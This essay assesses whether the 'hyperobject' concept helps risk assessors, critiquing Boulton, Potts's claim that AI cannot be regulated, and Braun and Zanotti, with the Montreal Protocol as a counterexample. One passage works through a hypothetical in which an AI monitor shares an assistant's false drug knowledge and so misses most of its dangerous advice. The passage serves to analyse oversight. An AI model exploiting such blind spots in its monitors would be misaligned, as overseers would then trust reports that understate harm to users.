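The hyperobject concept could help in three ways. It could help assessors identify a class of hazards that existing terms miss, change what they measure or do, or help people grasp a hazard they would otherwise overlook. Each would justify keeping the concept, but for different uses. If it only helped the public understand hazards, it would belong in a leaflet or an exhibition, and a regulator could leave it out of the calculations.

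*What Makes a Concept Good?*, by the political scientist Gerring (1999), lists eight criteria for concepts in social science. Two of them are that a concept should differ clearly from neighbouring concepts and that it should be useful in theories. A definition can meet the first of these and still be poor. For example, defining a human as a featherless animal with two legs distinguishes humans from other species but leaves out most of what people mean by the word. Gerring also warns that when several terms have similar meanings, researchers argue past one another and their findings don't accumulate. Adding a new term therefore has a drawback, and is justified only if the term does something that existing ones don't.

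### The five properties and their counterparts

The table compares Morton's five properties with the closest ideas assessors already use. *Lock-in* is the difficulty of giving up a technology once people and institutions have organised themselves around it.

| Morton's property | Nearest existing idea | What an assessor can measure | What is left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viscosity | Persistence and lock-in | How long a substance stays in the body, or what it would cost to stop using a system | The assessor is caught up in the hazard too |
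| Nonlocality | Spatial spread | Concentrations or numbers of users in different places | No local event is the thing itself |
| Temporal undulation | Delayed harm and long-lived stocks | The delay before harm appears, the lifetime of the substance and the rate of release | Such long periods feel strange to people |
| Phasing | Partial observation | Where and how often instruments take readings, and what they would miss | The thing has more dimensions than people can see |
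| Interobjectivity | Measurement through proxies, and interactions | How closely tree rings match rainfall, or whether two exposures do more harm together | Nobody ever meets the thing directly |

Klinke and Renn published criteria for spatial spread, duration, delay and irreversibility in 1999, eleven years before Morton introduced the word "hyperobject". They also included a criterion for what an assessor doesn't know, called *incertitude*, which they divided into statistical uncertainty, genuine uncertainty and ignorance. Wark argues in *From OOO to POO* (Public Seminar, 2015) that the hyperobject is a metaphor derived from sciences such as climate research. If so, the overlap between Morton's concept and these earlier criteria is not surprising.

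The older ideas also allow an assessor to calculate things. Suppose a pollutant reaches a harmful level in a river on ten days a year, scattered at random. An inspector who takes one sample a month, also on random days, has a chance of

1 − (355/365)¹² = 0.28

of finding at least one harmful day in a year. Weekly samples would raise the chance to about 76%. The idea of phasing would correctly warn the inspector that the pollutant may be there when the samples look clean, but only the calculation shows that monthly sampling will probably miss it.

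None of Morton's five properties of hyperobjects covers accumulation. Temporal undulation concerns how long something lasts, not whether more is being added. Plutonium sealed in a vault has the same half-life as plutonium leaking into a lake every day, but only the amount in the lake is growing. Interobjectivity means that we know a thing by its marks on other things, which is different from two exposures strengthening each other. An assessor who relied on these properties could describe a cumulative risk at length without asking how fast it was building up.

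Morton could reply that the properties matter in combination, and a short name for hazards that are both widespread and long-lasting would save some words. But a class is most worth naming when its members share more than the definition requires. For example, we can infer that an unfamiliar mammal has a four-chambered heart. If we learn only that something is a hyperobject, we still can't infer whether it is harmful, whether it is growing or who could stop it.

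### Assessing something from the inside

Most of what remains in the table would not change a measurement. The most likely exception is the idea that assessors are inside what they are assessing and have nothing unaffected to compare it with.

People can measure something from inside it, as astronomers have done in mapping much of the Milky Way. Having nothing unaffected to compare against is a serious problem, but epidemiologists and climate scientists had found partial ways around it long before Morton wrote about hyperobjects.

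A hazard is harder to assess when it affects the assessor's judgement. Suppose an AI assistant gives dangerous advice about a drug in 100 out of 10,000 conversations because it learned something false about the drug. The developer uses a related model to search the conversations for bad advice. That model learned the same false information about some doses, so it flags only 40 of the 100 cases. The developer reports a rate of 0.4% when the true rate is 1%. If doctors check the 40 flagged conversations, they will agree with the model every time, and the 0.4% figure will look reliable.

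To find the error, doctors would have to read a random sample of the conversations that the model did not flag. Of those 9,960 conversations, 60 contain dangerous advice, so a sample of 1,000 would include about six. The check would fail if the doctors had all learned about the drug from the assistant, because they would miss the same cases the model missed.

An assessor concerned about this problem would protect independent sources of judgement while they still exist. For example, a school system worried about students' writing could keep essays from before AI assistants and have teachers mark them together with new ones, without knowing which are which. Teachers who had become more lenient would be more lenient with both sets, so the comparison would still be fair. But it would fail if teachers no longer valued the quality that students had lost, since they would give no marks for it in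 either set.

Beck had already made most of this argument. In *Risk Society* he described a boomerang effect, in which hazards eventually reach the people who produce or profit from them, so nobody is fully outside their reach. He also pointed out that people depend on science to identify dangers that science helped to create. In later essays he argued that nobody can fully test a nuclear reactor before it is built, which turns society into the laboratory. In a 2006 lecture he said that the causes and effects of global risks are not confined to one place, can be separated by long delays, and are hard to connect reliably.

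Morton goes further than Beck by claiming that nobody has complete access to any object. That claim applies equally to the contaminated medical review and a clean one, so it gives an assessor no reason to treat them differently. Beck's version is more useful because it concerns particular people and institutions, and an assessor can find out where they got their information.

### The hyperthreat

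Three works use the hyperobject concept to recommend actions, so readers can check how much of each recommendation comes from the concept.

Boulton, who writes about climate change and security, developed the concept of a *hyperthreat*, which covers global warming and environmental destruction in general. She keeps all five of Morton's properties but rejects what she takes to be Morton's view that humanity has become powerless. She argues that people can still limit the damage and may be able to restore some ecosystems. She draws on military thinking about how societies mobilise against an overwhelming danger, and on just war theory, which concerns when a group has good reason to fight.

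Her reading of Morton may be too strong. *Read Introducing the idea of ‘hyperobjects’ by Timothy Morton* (2020), a reader's notes on a magazine article by Morton, includes a line, apparently Morton's, that we are "obliged to do something about them, because we can think them". An obligation to act would make little sense if nobody could do anything. The five properties also do not settle whether people can act. Carbon dioxide is spread around the planet and lasts for centuries, but people can still decide how much more of it to release.

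Boulton also asks who is to blame. Security analysts traditionally distinguished hazards, such as a storm or a train driver who falls asleep, from threats, which involve a conscious intention to do harm. She thinks global warming breaks down this distinction, because some people contribute to it unwittingly by living in a society that runs on fossil fuels, while others lobby or spread disinformation to prevent action. Decision-makers seldom see or hear the victims, who include other species, future generations and people in poverty. She argues that decision-makers are far more removed from these victims than a drone operator is from the people a strike kills.

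Considering culpability could change a risk assessment. Someone assessing a persistent chemical would ask whether its manufacturer supplied the safety data, who gains if the evidence remains unclear, and which victims have nobody to speak for them. These are good questions, but they come from threat analysis and from Nixon's work on slow violence. By Boulton's own account, Morton's hyperobject concept does not deal with culpability at all.

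The military comparison can also mislead. An army usually knows whom it is fighting, but someone who drives to work both adds to global warming and suffers from it. Placing unwitting contributions on a spectrum of hostile intent also obscures the difference between a commuter and a company that hides its own research. An assessor would need to separate the two, because a regulator might fine the company but offer the commuter better bus service.

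### Potts's argument against regulating AI

The economist Potts (2025) makes the much more sweeping argument in *Governing Hyperobjects* that AI is a hyperobject and therefore cannot be regulated in the traditional sense. He puts it in the same class as global warming, nuclear waste, the internet and blockchains (shared digital records that many computers maintain).

Potts bases his argument on *control theory*, the study of how to steer a system by measuring what it does and correcting it, as a thermostat does with a room. He argues that a regulator must stand outside the system and have a model of it. Neither is possible with a hyperobject, because everyone is inside it and it is too large and too hidden to observe fully. He concludes that any attempt to make AI understandable to the state, restrict what it may do and enforce those restrictions is "doomed to failure".

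Potts recommends rules that communities develop and build into the technology. One example is a *smart contract*, a program on a blockchain that carries out an agreement automatically when set conditions are met. He also suggests treating AI as a new kind of agent that people would have to find ways to cooperate with, somewhat as diplomats do.

One of Potts's own examples counts against the claim that regulators need to be outside the system they regulate. To explain control theory, he describes a central bank that watches inflation and adjusts interest rates. But a central bank is part of the economy. It cannot observe every transaction, so it relies on a price index based on a sample of goods. Its models are often wrong, and it corrects its decisions as new figures arrive. If this counts as regulation, a regulator can work from inside a system with an incomplete view of it.

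### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which countries agreed to cut production of CFCs and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is a stronger counterexample. Ozone depletion fits Potts's description of a hyperobject about as well as global warming does. The chemicals came from refrigerators, spray cans and foams all over the world, and spread through the whole atmosphere. CFC-12, one of the most common, lasts about 100 years on average, so roughly 60% of any amount remains after 50 years. Nobody could see the damage without instruments, and the negotiators all lived under the ozone layer themselves.

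The treaty worked anyway. It originally required countries to halve their use of CFCs, and later amendments banned them completely. Every UN member state has ratified it, and countries have phased out almost 99% of the ozone-depleting substances it bans. A 2022 UN assessment projected that the ozone layer would recover to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over the Antarctic.

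Governments acted on ozone depletion without a complete view of the ozone layer. They limited each country's production and imports of ozone-depleting chemicals, which they could count. To add up different chemicals, they weighted each by how much ozone it destroys compared with CFC-11. A tonne of halon 1301, used in fire extinguishers, counts as ten tonnes, and a tonne of the refrigerant HCFC-22 counts as 0.055 tonnes. The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and rich countries paid into a fund to help poorer ones switch to substitutes.

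Partial observation was even enough to detect cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising for several years, although countries were reporting almost no production. Scientists used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities took action.

Potts also writes that the only reliable way to find out what a hyperobject will do is to let it run and watch. But Molina and Rowland warned about CFCs eleven years before scientists reported the Antarctic ozone loss. They did not predict where the worst loss would occur or how severe it would be, so observation was still essential. Their warning still led some countries, including the United States, to ban most CFC spray cans in the 1970s.

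Potts could answer, correctly, that CFCs were unusually easy to regulate. A fairly small number of companies made them, engineers found substitutes, and officials could count tonnes. Carbon dioxide comes from almost every part of the economy, which helps to explain why countries have made less progress on it. The number of producers, the cost of substitutes and the ease of measurement can explain why regulation went better in one case than in the other, but the five properties cannot, because global warming and ozone depletion share all of them.

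AI has a mixture of these features. Few companies develop the most capable models, which makes regulation easier, but nobody has a unit for adding up the harms of different models, whereas governments had one for CFCs. Copies of open-weight models would also remain after a ban on supply, as CFCs did in old refrigerators and insulating foam. Because of these obstacles, the success of the Montreal Protocol doesn't show that regulating AI would be easy, but it does show that Potts needs a better reason for saying that it is impossible.

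### Regulating the parts

Potts concedes that a single AI system can be "targeted, contained and regulated" like an ordinary object. In his view, AI is a hyperobject only as a developing global phenomenon, with properties that no single system has. He is right that a whole can have properties that its parts lack. For example, a thousand factories can together exceed a safe level of emissions even if each obeys its own limit.

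But regulators can influence a whole by acting on its parts. A government can't control a country's traffic directly, but it can license drivers, inspect cars and charge for entering a city centre. If every AI system can be regulated, a government could set a shared limit, require developers to report how many people use their models, or stop one supplier from serving every hospital. It would have to estimate the total effect and revise the rules when the estimate proved wrong. Given his concession, Potts can claim at most that rules for single systems will miss some combined effects. That is true, and it is a reason to measure those effects.

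Potts's alternative also depends on the kind of observation that he says regulators can't have. If a smart contract charged a developer whenever its assistant caused too much dependence, somebody would have to measure the dependence. Somebody would also have to make the developer accept the contract, because a developer with a harmful product has little reason to volunteer. Potts hopes that people and machines could learn together by combining local knowledge with computing power. Perhaps they could, but a government agency could use the same methods.

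Potts takes the idea of community rules from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how people share fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems without ruining them. Her work supports him less than he suggests. One feature she found in arrangements that lasted was a clear boundary around the resource and the people entitled to use it, but Potts says hyperobjects don't have clear boundaries.

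His proposal to cooperate with AI does not follow from AI being a hyperobject either. Nuclear waste is also a hyperobject, and nobody can negotiate with it. If people one day need to bargain with AI systems, it will be because those systems can pursue goals and respond to offers. An assessor would have to establish those abilities separately, and a single system on one computer could have them.

### Governing by experiment

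*Challenging the Cosmocracy of Certainty and Engaging the AI Hyperpharmakon* (Braun and Zanotti, 2026) uses the hyperobject concept to criticise rules that sort AI systems into fixed levels of risk. It combines the concept with the *pharmakon*, a Greek word for a drug that may cure or poison depending on the dose and the circumstances. It calls generative AI a *hyperpharmakon* because it can both help and harm on an enormous scale. For example, an assistant that helps a doctor write letters may also weaken the doctor's own judgement.

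Braun and Zanotti distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. *Operational uncertainty* is about things that people know they don't know and could in principle find out, such as how often an assistant recommends a wrong dose. *Radical uncertainty* is about things that nobody can predict or put a number on, which might include what people will regard as a harm after living with AI assistants for thirty years. Braun and Zanotti argue that regulators treat radical uncertainty as if it were operational. The EU, for example, divides AI systems into unacceptable, high, limited and minimal risk, and requires human oversight of high-risk systems as if somebody could always supervise them.

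They want regulators to keep regulating, but with different methods. They favour an *ethics of practice*, judging an AI system by its effects in a particular setting, including who benefits, who is harmed and who owns it. They would govern mainly through *regulatory sandboxes*, in which a company tries out a product under a regulator's supervision, usually for a limited time. Standards and categories would remain open to challenge, and citizens would take part in face-to-face discussions.

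Much of this is sensible, but it doesn't depend on AI being a hyperobject. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority created an early sandbox for financial products, which would suit a payment app used in one city as well as a global technology. Paz doesn't use the concept either, but recommends treating rules as experiments because of how companies adapt. The AI Act's categories are also less fixed than the criticism implies, because the European Commission can add uses to the high-risk list.

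Sandboxes are also poorly suited to slow or rare harms. Suppose an assistant causes a serious breakdown in one user per thousand each year. A six-month sandbox with 1,000 users would have only a 39% chance of including at least one case, and nobody could tell from one case whether the assistant was the cause. Braun and Zanotti want experiments to continue indefinitely, which would help, provided someone kept following the same people and had a comparison group.

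They also want governance to be open to change in response to what it governs. This could produce a moving baseline if regulators revised their idea of acceptable dependence every few years to match how people had come to use AI. Regulators could avoid this problem and still revise the rules if they also kept a fixed record of the original standard.

Boulton wants governments to mobilise against the threat, Potts wants rules outside conventional regulation, and Braun and Zanotti want a more experimental and democratic kind of regulation. This disagreement alone would not show that the hyperobject concept is empty, because people can draw different conclusions from a good theory. But the reasoning that leads to each recommendation comes from outside the concept. Boulton takes it from military thought, Potts from control theory, and Braun and Zanotti from theories of uncertainty and participation.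 Klinke and Renn, by contrast, attach a strategy to each of their six classes of risk, so classifying a hazard gives an assessor some guidance on what to do about it.

### Whether the term helps people understand a hazard

The concept may still help people imagine a hazard they know only through graphs and reports. Morton has had many readers outside philosophy, and the images are memorable. Boulton quotes one in which hyperobjects loom into human time like the lengthening shadow of a tree across a lawn.

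In the review article *Climate change as a 'hyperobject'*, Boulton (2016) concluded that Morton's work shows the value of art and philosophy in helping people to perceive climate change and understand how it may feel. But she noted debate over whether Morton's attempt to wake people up abruptly spurs them to adjust or is so harsh that it leaves them feeling powerless. She found it concerning that Morton connects human vulnerability with shame and humiliation. She thought Morton's writing was brilliant in places but so obscure in others that many readers might miss the more valuable ideas.

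Her review is an informed judgement of the texts and doesn't measure their effect on readers. No published experiment appears to test whether calling something a hyperobject changes what people understand or do. Researchers have tested many other ways of presenting climate change, and large trials have usually found small effects. Liu and colleagues found a clearer benefit for yes-or-no graphs, but it was in how serious people thought the effect of climate change was, not in what they did about it.

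A test of the hyperobject would not be difficult. Researchers could randomly divide people into three groups. One would read a plain description of a persistent chemical, another would read the same facts with an explanation of hyperobjects, and the third would read something unrelated. The plain description matters because almost any clear explanation would probably do better than none. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups, the researchers would need

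2 × (2.80 / 0.2)² = 392

people in each group, or about 1,200 altogether.

The researchers should test understanding as well as concern. They could ask readers a question like Sterman and Booth Sweeney's: will the amount of a chemical fall if factories release less of it than before, but still more than breaks down over the same period? A reader might find the hyperobject fascinating and still get this wrong, since Morton's five properties don't include accumulation. The researchers should also ask whether readers think anybody can do something about the chemical, and ask again several weeks later. Potts concluded from the concept that regulation was bound to fail. If ordinary readers concluded the same, the term could make a hazard more vivid but reduce their support for limits on it.
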